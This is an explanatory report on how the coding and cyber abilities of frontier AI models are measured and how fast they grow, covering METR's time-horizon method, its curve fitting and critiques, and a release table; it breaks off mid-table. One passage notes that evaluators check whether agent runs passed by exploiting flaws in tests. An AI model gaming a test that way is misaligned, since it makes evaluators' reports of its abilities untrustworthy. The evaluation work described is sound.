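# How fast frontier AI models are improving at coding and cyber tasks

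## What is being compared when one AI model is measured against the next?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release new large language models several times a year. The developers and a few outside groups test each new model on tasks that earlier models also attempted. The tasks that get the most attention are writing or repairing software and finding security weaknesses in it. The results, ordered by release date, give a rough measure of how fast AI capability is growing. Developers use this measure when deciding what safeguards a model needs, and forecasters extrapolate from it to guess what models will be able to do a year or two later.

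A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. GPT-4 was one when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but stopped being one long ago. OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra a frontier model in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the announcement of its November 2026 models. A *model generation* is a new release that replaces an earlier model from the same developer, as Claude Opus 5 replaced Claude Opus 4.8 in July 2026.

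A newer model is not always a better one, though. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the testing report published with the model, that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had released about six weeks earlier. Developers also sell several models side by side. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family has a flagship, Sol, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. An evaluator who compared Luna with an older flagship would learn little about progress at the frontier. The charts in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, therefore plot the best result so far at each date, so a weaker new model leaves the line flat.

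Even a single name can cover several versions. Developers save copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, as they train it, and later checkpoints can be stronger. One published set of test results lists "Claude Mythos Preview (early)", which presumably differs slightly from the model customers got. In August 2026, OpenAI issued an update on GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna with a new assessment of their cyber capabilities, so a score for "GPT-5.6 Sol" may need a date.

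### A coding task and a security task

Suppose a hotel's booking program charges guests for an extra night whenever a stay runs past the end of a month. In a typical coding test, the model receives the program's source code and a user's complaint about the bug, and has to find and rewrite the faulty lines. The evaluator then runs small test programs, hidden from the model, that call the booking code and check its answers. Some of these tests failed before the repair and must now pass. Others passed before and must still pass, so a repair that breaks something else gets no credit. SWE-bench, a public set of coding tasks that many developers report scores on, works this way, with bugs from real open-source projects.

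The security counterpart is capture the flag, an exercise that specialists have long used for training and competitions. The evaluator sets up a program with a deliberate weakness and hides a string of characters, the flag, where an ordinary user should not be able to reach it. The model succeeds if it returns the exact string. AISI sorts its cyber tasks into four levels of difficulty. Its "apprentice" tasks suit a person with less than a year of experience, while its "expert" tasks typically call for more than ten years.

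A computer can grade both tasks in moments by running the tests or checking whether the string matches. Few other abilities are so easy to grade. To find out whether models could write usable instructions for biology experiments, AISI needed a ten-point rubric, AI graders to apply it, and a laboratory to try out some of the instructions. Automatic grading lets evaluators run each task many times with little human labour and apply the same rule to models released years apart. This is a large part of why coding and cyber are the most closely tracked abilities. But the grade covers only what the tests check, so a repair can pass every hidden test and still be code that the program's owners would refuse to use.

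### From a model to a score

A language model by itself only produces text. To fix a bug, it has to open files, run commands and respond to the results. A model that works this way over many steps, using tools such as a command line, is an *agent*. The *scaffold* is the software that sends the model's commands to the computer, returns the output to the model and repeats the process. Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, and OpenAI's, Codex, are scaffolds, as is ReAct, a simple loop that researchers often use as a baseline.

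The scaffold can matter as much as the model. On SWE-bench, AISI compared the strongest model of the day in a basic scaffold with the strongest agent built by then. In late 2024, the better scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. AISI also found that, historically, the newest model in a basic scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent. If an evaluator changes the model and the scaffold at once, it's hard to know which produced the gain. The gap between basic and better scaffolds has narrowed in AISI's more recent tests, but AISI cannot tell whether scaffolds now matter less, SWE-bench is running out of hard tasks, or scaffold builders just need time to catch up with new models. In a simpler example, earlier Claude models struggled with Pokémon FireRed even with extra help from a scaffold, whereas Claude Fable 5, according to Anthropic, finished the game from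 screenshots alone.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are fragments of words, and the *token budget* is the maximum number of tokens a model may process in one attempt. An agent that has to stop after one million tokens may fail a task it would have finished with ten million. Larger budgets cost more. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a list price of $40 per million output tokens.

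A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the *pass rate* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so evaluators repeat each task, usually ten times at AISI and six times at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI agents. An agent that repairs the booking program in three runs out of six has a pass rate of 50% on that task. An average over many tasks can hide large differences between them. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, breaks down the results of OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR uses pass rates like these to estimate a model's *time horizon*, the task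 length, in human expert time, at which it expects the model to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

A benchmark reaches *saturation* when models solve nearly all of it, so it can no longer distinguish between them. Two models that both score 99% may differ greatly on harder work. METR reached the limit of its own tasks in May 2026. On the day it added a result for Claude Mythos Preview, it also warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

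*Elicitation* is the work evaluators do to get a model to perform at its best. METR first tries a new model on a small practice set of tasks, chooses a scaffold that suits it and fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability. It then starts the roughly 1,000 runs on a separate, larger set, so that it doesn't tune the setup to the tasks that count. Afterwards staff check whether the token budget was large enough and whether any run passed by exploiting a flaw in the test. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is, and AISI acknowledges that its own results may generally understate what models can do at their best.

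A score applies to a specific combination of checkpoint, scaffold, budget and effort. Evaluators try to keep the scaffold, budget and effort the same from one model to the next, but they can't do so completely, because a scaffold that suits one model may handicap another.

### Why coding and cyber are tracked together

METR mixes software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks in one benchmark, which is reasonable because the skills overlap. Looking for a weakness in a program means reading unfamiliar code, working out how it behaves and often writing more code to check a guess. A model that gets better at programming will probably get better at finding weaknesses too.

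Developers also train the two abilities in much the same way. They let a model attempt a task many times, have a program check each attempt, and adjust the model towards the attempts that passed. Hidden tests and flags supply exactly the kind of check that this needs. So the abilities that are easiest to measure are also among the easiest to train, which is a reason for caution about reading progress in coding and cyber as progress in everything. (METR did find similar exponential trends in other fields, though with different time horizons.)

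The third reason is fear of what models with these skills could do. Anthropic's announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 9, 2026) says that "Mythos-class" models, the company's most capable, can make cyberattacks substantially easier and cheaper to commit. The same skill helps defenders find and fix weaknesses first. The worry about coding is less direct. Much of AI research consists of writing and running software, so models that do this well could speed up the development of their successors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) addresses both concerns. It treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" in cybersecurity but says that none reaches that level in "AI Self-Improvement". "High" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back. AISI also runs both cyber tests and simplified AI research tasks.

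### The releases

These are the models that matter most for the comparisons.

| Date | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (limited release) | Anthropic |
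| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI |
| June 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| July 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI |
| July 24, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic |
| November 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic |
| November 17, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI |

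The dates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 come from their system cards, and the date for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from a pre-release evaluation in METR's *Updates*. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) places GPT-6 Astra in September, and *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) noted the arrival of that model's successor on November 17.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. They belong to the Mythos class, a tier above the company's Opus models. Anthropic released the first model in that tier, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Its successor followed in June as Fable 5, for everyone, and Mythos 5, for approved users. Fable 5 uses separate AI systems, called classifiers, to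 detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic suspended both on June 12 after an export control directive from the US government, and later restored access. The arrangement continued with version 5.2, and organisations can now apply for Mythos through verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences.

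For coding the difference hardly matters, since Anthropic says that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never set off the classifiers. But it determines the results of security tests. When Anthropic ran cyber tests on Fable 5 with flagged requests blocked, the classifiers kept it from making any progress, so measuring the underlying model's security abilities requires testing Mythos. The names also make the step from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 look bigger than it was. Anthropic told Glasswing users to expect Mythos 5 to be comparable or somewhat stronger in most cases, at less than half the price.

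### Who measures, and with what access

Developers see the most because they hold every checkpoint, including those of models they never release, and can test a model during training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, has a section on "iterative model evaluations". Developers also choose which results to publish and have a commercial interest in good ones.

METR depends on the developers for early access. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol before release, METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and the model's raw chain of thought, the working text it produces before answering. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Under METR's confidentiality rules (METR, 2026), only the researchers directly involved know about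 a nonpublic model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR takes no funding from AI companies but uses a significant quantity of free tokens from them. AISI is one of METR's funders, so the two best-known outside evaluators are not entirely separate.

Outside evaluators' access is growing, though perhaps by less than it seems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026) announced that METR and three other organisations would begin work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access, but safety researchers said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme fell far short of that promise.

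AISI began testing models in November 2023 and had tested more than 30 by the time of its trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025. Some developers give it access around a launch. Anthropic, for example, mentions a "brief initial testing window" in which AISI probed the safeguards of Fable 5. As a government body, AISI has less reason than a developer to present a model favorably, but its work is harder for outsiders to check because it withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Its trends report is also not intended to compare specific models or developers.

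Epoch AI, a research group, mostly runs benchmarks on models that are already available and collects scores that others have published. It then combines the results into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This gives it broader coverage than METR, whose page lists no time horizon for some recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. However, the scores Epoch collects depend on the scaffolds, budgets and elicitation that the original testers used.

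## How does a set of pass rates become a "time horizon" and a doubling time?

A pass rate means little without knowing how hard the tasks were. METR measures difficulty by how long the tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, using about 170 tasks and 13 models released since 2019. The paper reduced each model's passes and failures to a single time horizon, then fitted a growth rate to the horizons.

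### How METR gets the human times

The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Finding a fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a slow program for testing trading strategies takes eight hours.

For most of the longer tasks, METR pays contractors to do the work while being timed. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They work in the same computer environment as the AI agents, and METR records their screens and audio to catch cheating. They earn bonuses for finishing and for beating other contractors' times. METR staff did the shortest tasks on a web page that stopped a timer when they chose an answer. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts,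 totaling 2,529 hours.

When several people finish the same task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean gives a slow outlier less influence, and it suits the later steps, which use the logarithm of time. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, estimated in a METR note (January 2026) that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

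METR leaves out failed human attempts. Of the 558 attempts at tasks longer than about a minute, only 286 succeeded. If nobody finished a task, or nobody tried it, a researcher estimates how long it would take. The original paper used such estimates for 21 of its 169 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) moved to a larger set of 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that 29% of the times in that set are estimates. In the original set, the 66 shortest tasks all had measured times. If that is still true, about 40% of the longer tasks now have estimated times.

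The contractors also start each task without prior context. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of them real problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At that ratio, a task that METR counts as two hours would take about 7 to 24 minutes for someone who knew the code well. METR suggests thinking of the human times as those of a new hire or a freelancer.

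### Fitting the curve

Next, METR runs the model on every task six times (about eight in the original paper) and marks each run as a pass or a failure. Some tasks produce a graded score, such as how much faster a program became. For these, METR sets the pass mark at roughly human performance, so a run that gets most of the way there counts as a failure.

Many tasks belong to families of close variants, such as crosswords of different sizes. A model that can do one can usually do the others, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones.

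METR then fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The values h and b describe the model under test, and a computer searches for the pair that makes its observed passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel, exp(0) is 1, and the predicted success rate is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope b determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

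In August 2025, for example, METR measured GPT-5's 50% horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post, relayed the matching 80% figure of 25 minutes. These two figures determine b. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so b × log₂(137/25) must equal the natural logarithm of 4. That is b × 2.45 = 1.39, which gives b ≈ 0.57.

Once h and b are known, the curve gives a predicted success rate for a task of any length. For eight hours (480 minutes), log₂(137/480) is −1.81. Multiplying by b gives −1.02, and 1/(1 + exp(1.02)) is about 0.26, so GPT-5 should succeed in about 26% of attempts at eight-hour tasks. The same calculation gives 98% for a one-minute task, 66% for an hour and 13% for 24 hours. Each doubling of the task's length cuts the odds of success by about 43%.

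Because this slope is gentle, the horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. GPT-5's 80% horizon is less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. Extending the curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 30 seconds, but METR doesn't publish figures like that. In a METR note, Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could pass more than 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

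The 80% figure is also read from the fitted curve rather than measured separately. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, and every task affects both. Kwa points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at tasks it usually fails, because the improvement flattens the whole curve.

GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many tasks are typical. Nguyen and Fithian measured how often all of a model's runs on one task had the same outcome. If the fitted curve were right and the runs were independent, this would happen for about 60% of model-task pairs, but it happens for 83%. A model mostly either can do a task or can't, so repeating a task adds much less information than adding a new one.

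### From horizons to a doubling time

To estimate growth, METR plots the horizons of the record-setting models against the dates developers announced them. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon using ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared distances from the line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale represents exponential growth. If its slope is 1.7 doublings a year, the doubling time is one year divided by 1.7, or about seven months. For models released from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 212 days.

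Kwa and colleagues estimated the uncertainty with a *bootstrap*, which imitates drawing a fresh set of tasks by resampling the existing ones. Each round picks task families at random, some more than once and others not at all. It then does the same for the tasks within each family and the runs within each task, and recalculates the doubling time. Across 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of doubling times ran from 171 to 249 days.

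The release dates are used only in this last step. Nguyen and Fithian note that the fit for an individual model involves no assumption that horizons grow, and they don't dispute the exponential growth that METR found.

The estimated growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. Tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for AI models, so a set that happens to contain many easy ones will raise every model's horizon but have little effect on the growth rate.

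### Why two models don't make a trend

A rough doubling time can be calculated without a trend line by comparing a new model with an earlier one. On its original set of tasks, METR estimated a time horizon of 137 minutes for GPT-5 and 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes) for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 109 days later. The ratio is 289/137, or 2.11, and log₂(2.11) is 1.08. The horizon therefore doubled 1.08 times in 109 days, or about once every 100 days.

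Suppose the ratio is wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the true ratio is 4.2, there were 2.08 doublings and each took about 50 days, so progress was about twice as fast as the first estimate. If it's 1.05, there was less than a tenth of a doubling, and at that rate a full one would take about 1,400 days, or nearly four years.

An error of a factor of two is likely too pessimistic for the ratio of two models' time horizons. According to Kwa's METR note, that has been the typical error in each direction for a single model, and comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because both attempted the same tasks. But an error of only 40% in the ratio still gives a doubling time anywhere from 70 to 185 days. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 was also unusually wide, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and it includes METR's best estimate for GPT-5.

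A long series is much less sensitive to measurement errors. If GPT-2's horizon was three seconds in 2019 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 59 minutes in early 2025, the horizon doubled a little over ten times in six years, or about once every 215 days. A factor-of-two error in the ratio of those horizons would add or remove only one doubling, changing the estimate to about 195 or 240 days. Kwa similarly notes that GPT-2's horizon could be anything from half a second to three seconds without changing the trend much. The long-run rate is therefore fairly secure, but the rate over the last few months, which is usually what people want to know, is the hardest to estimate.

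### What a time horizon does not mean

Kwa describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long the work takes people, not how long the model runs. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and METR doesn't use their running time in the calculation. The labour has to be serial because some long jobs are only collections of short ones. By METR's definition, a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out.

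The time horizon doesn't measure the share of jobs that AI can do. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a program that checks the answer, and none requires working with other people. Outside software, METR found fairly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

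Some kinds of work may have no useful time horizon. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a job and a model's chance of completing it. The price ought to reflect the hours a job takes, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why it doesn't predict success.

People also can't assume they can hand over every task shorter than the horizon, because half the attempts at tasks as long as the horizon fail, and someone has to check which ones. Kwa expects that doubling the horizon would not double the work automated, partly because the remaining failures would be more complicated and take people longer to sort out.

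### How much depends on the choice of curve?

In March 2026 METR found an error in its calculation. The software had included a penalty on steep slopes, a form of regularisation, which made all the fitted curves slightly too flat. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Alexander Barry then examined the other modelling choices in a note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time and was the most sensitive to these choices.

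In one of his checks, Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every run on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its record.

The cause is the shape of the curve, which predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. Even a few careless failures there are very unlikely under a steep curve, so the fitted curve becomes flatter and crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. For a weaker model, failures on long tasks would limit this shift, but METR had no tasks longer than about 30 hours, so there was little to limit it for Opus 4.6.

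Other changes also lowered the estimate. The figure for a shared slope is worked out from Barry's results, and the rest are his.

| How the horizon is calculated | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method, after the correction | 12 h |
| All runs on tasks under 15 minutes count as passes | 9 h |
| The same slope b for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
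| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks and the noise correction together | 5 h 20 min |

Most of the 40% drop when only private tasks are counted comes from a few long machine learning problems among the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the set. Opus 4.6 did far better on those problems than Opus 4.5. Leaked answers seem an unlikely explanation, since Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks and Barry found no sign that the model had memorised them. The model also does well on similar problems elsewhere. Barry thinks the result just illustrates the noise in a small set of tasks.

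METR's 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), so it covers all of these figures, though the lowest only barely. That doesn't make them equally likely. Barry tested several curves by fitting them without one family of tasks and then predicting the results on that family. The version with the same slope for every model predicted best. That's a reason to think 12 hours was too high, and Barry says most of the reasonable changes he tried lower recent 50% horizons.

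The 80% horizons are less reliable. Barry's alternative curves raise them by up to a factor of two, while Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that they are about ten times too high because they don't account for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. Barry and Moss are probably not measuring quite the same thing, since their corrections go in opposite directions, so it seems safest to use the 80% horizons only to compare models that METR has measured in the same way.

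Moss also fitted four trend lines to the horizons and found that all four matched past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR compared an exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola and favoured the exponential, but its comparison covered only models released up to March 2025.

### Does a longer task mean a harder one?

The method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian checked this with *item response theory*, which exam designers use to estimate each question's difficulty and each candidate's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They used AI models' results to estimate how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI, then plotted that difficulty against human time.

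The relation is close to a straight line over most of the range, as METR assumes. But it's nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for an AI model than one that takes 3. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

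Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons using the bent line. On task families left out of the fit, their predictions beat the older method's on all 12 scores they calculated. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which were largely from the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. The flat stretch therefore casts doubt on the size of some steps around 2023 and 2024 but has little bearing on the newest results.

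Other evidence supports METR's assumption as a rough overall rule. *BRIDGE* (2026) also inferred difficulty from AI results on METR's tasks, and found that a straight line in the logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variation in difficulty. This doesn't really contradict Nguyen and Fithian, because a straight line can fit the whole range well and still be wrong in the middle. The tasks run from about one second to 30 hours, nearly 17 doublings, and the flat stretch covers only four of them.

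METR had anticipated this weakness. In January, Kwa wrote that a flexible curve would be better, but gave several reasons for not using one, including the small number of tasks and the wish to keep the method easy to understand. In March, Barry tried fitting a separate flexible curve to each model, but these predicted no better than the simple curve. Nguyen and Fithian got their improvement by using one flexible curve for all the models.

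Nguyen and Fithian's most surprising result is that METR's chart almost exactly matches the ability scores that item response theory also gives each model. These scores have no units, so Nguyen and Fithian stretched and shifted them to fit the chart as closely as possible, which gave an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. METR's numbers followed the ability scores more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. They suggest that METR's method may be estimating general ability on these tasks, and that the label "hours" is less reliable.

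Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the straight line may not continue beyond 30 hours. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Whether difficulty keeps rising steadily with task length at these lengths therefore needs to be checked again with the new data.

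### What if the human times are wrong?

METR's intervals treat the human times as exact, but they contain errors. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts come within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates come within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest tend to be those whose times came out too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Barry estimates that correcting for this would lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though he can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

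Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes that person more than six hours, so excluding the attempt makes the task look shorter than it is. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong on November 29, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa says METR left failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, but he agrees that including them would increase the measured task lengths. The two corrections are similar in size and opposite in direction, so the published horizons may be more accurate than either correction alone suggests.

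ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people doing the same task would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

This stability follows mostly from arithmetic. If the people METR hired had all been 2.3 times slower, every task's measured time would be 2.3 times longer, and so would every model's horizon, but the number of doublings between any two models would be the same.

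An error that grows with task length is more serious. Suppose METR's times are right for 15-minute tasks but twice too long for 16-hour tasks. A model that advances from one to the other would appear to have doubled its time horizon six times, when it had really doubled it five times. If that took two years, the apparent doubling time would be four months and the real one nearly five. Kwa argues that, over the full range of task lengths, errors of this kind couldn't change the long-run doubling time much. But he also passes on a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so if METR has systematically misjudged how long they take, it could also be wrong about how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests a related bias, that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. The public data can't settle this, and ErnestScribbler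 has asked METR for the data to test it.

METR's change to a larger set of tasks only partly checks for these problems. The new horizons mostly fell within the old intervals, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) found that 155 of the 170 old tasks are also in the new set. Any errors in the times for those tasks would therefore be in both sets.

Using the human data differently gives a much faster growth rate. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares models with the contractors' own success rates, which also fall as tasks get longer, and measures the task length up to which a model is more reliable than the people. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The faster rate is partly a result of the method. The horizon is the length at which the model's success curve crosses the human one, and as the two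 curves become parallel, that length grows towards infinity. A model that was slightly more reliable than people at every length would have no finite horizon.

### Does the vertical axis measure capability?

Even if all the human times were perfect, it would still be unclear what it means for a horizon to double. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal intervals, unlike the Celsius scale, where each degree is the same amount of warming. Scores can rank models, but in his view they can't show that one improvement was twice as big as another, so they can't show that capability is growing exponentially or levelling off.

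His argument starts with the observation that a plot of the share of tasks each model solves, without the human times, looks much like METR's usual chart with its logarithmic axis. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to roughly six more percentage points of tasks solved. That is about what an even spread of tasks would produce, since nearly 17 doublings separate the shortest task from the longest and each would contain about 6% of the tasks. A steady gain in the share of tasks solved then becomes exponential growth in the horizon, because each further 6% of tasks are twice as long as the last.

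Lewis accepts that this doesn't follow from the definition alone, because METR measured the human times separately and they could have been unrelated to what AI models find difficult. But he thinks the exponential may come from how people work, since the time a person needs seems to rise very steeply as a task approaches the limit of their ability. A child might need weeks with a textbook to solve a problem that takes a mathematics student an hour, but few would say that the student is hundreds of times better at maths. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, then steady growth in ability would produce exponential growth in horizons.

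Lewis also shows what would follow if capability were proportional to the horizon. On METR's later figures, Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. The gap of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so one minor version update would have been a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI. Lewis admits that this pair is a convenient choice, since Opus 4.6 was above the trend and its interval was very wide. But the same result follows for any quantity that more than doubles between two releases, and he finds the pattern between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 as well.

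This is a good argument against saying that a model with twice the horizon is twice as capable, but it is weaker against METR's narrower claim. Kwa describes the horizon as a way to turn benchmark results into an intuitive comparison with people. A doubling time of seven months means that the length of the tasks on which the best models succeed half the time, measured by how long people take to do them, doubles every seven months. That can be true or false whether or not capability has a natural scale. It also has some practical meaning, because people are paid by the hour.

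Using the logarithm of the horizon avoids the absurd result about Opus 4.6, but Lewis's objection still applies. For example, Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch where equal steps on the logarithmic axis were not equal steps in difficulty. The objection also applies to their ability scores, because the distances between them depend on the curve they assumed for turning ability into a chance of success. This problem matters most for claims that progress has sped up. A bend in METR's line shows that the length of tasks began to double faster, but a different and equally defensible axis could make the same bend sharper or remove it.

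## How fast have models improved at writing software?

In 2019, GPT-2 had a time horizon of about two seconds, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. METR has used three sets of tasks, and the same model can have a different horizon on each, so every figure needs a label showing which set it comes from. The original set is Time Horizon 1 (TH1). Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1) replaced it in January 2026, and an update on November 20, 2026 added TH2.

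The table gives 50% horizons for some of the models METR has measured. The January column predates the March 2026 correction, so its longer horizons are probably somewhat too high.

| Released | Model | TH1 | TH1.1, January 2026 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 2 sec | – | – |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 5 min | 3.5 min | – |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 9 min | 5 min | – |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 1 h | – |
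| April 2025 | o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | – |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 1 h 49 min | – | – |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min | – |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 53 min | – | – |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 4 h 53 min (TH1.1, corrected) |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 12 h (TH1.1, corrected) |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (early) | – | – | above 16 h (TH1.1, unreliable) |
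| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | – | about a work week (TH2) |

The figures near the bottom rest on few tasks. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in METR's set that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. With so few tasks left to fail, a few lucky or unlucky results can move the time horizon by hours.

METR had the same problem in June with Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a level of difficulty the model clearly couldn't manage. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, but it sometimes misread detailed instructions. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities and did not publish a time horizon, saying only that the results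 were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance.

### How long does a doubling take?

METR has published several doubling times based on different periods and tasks. The last column shows the factor by which horizons would grow in a year at each rate.

| Period | Tasks | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
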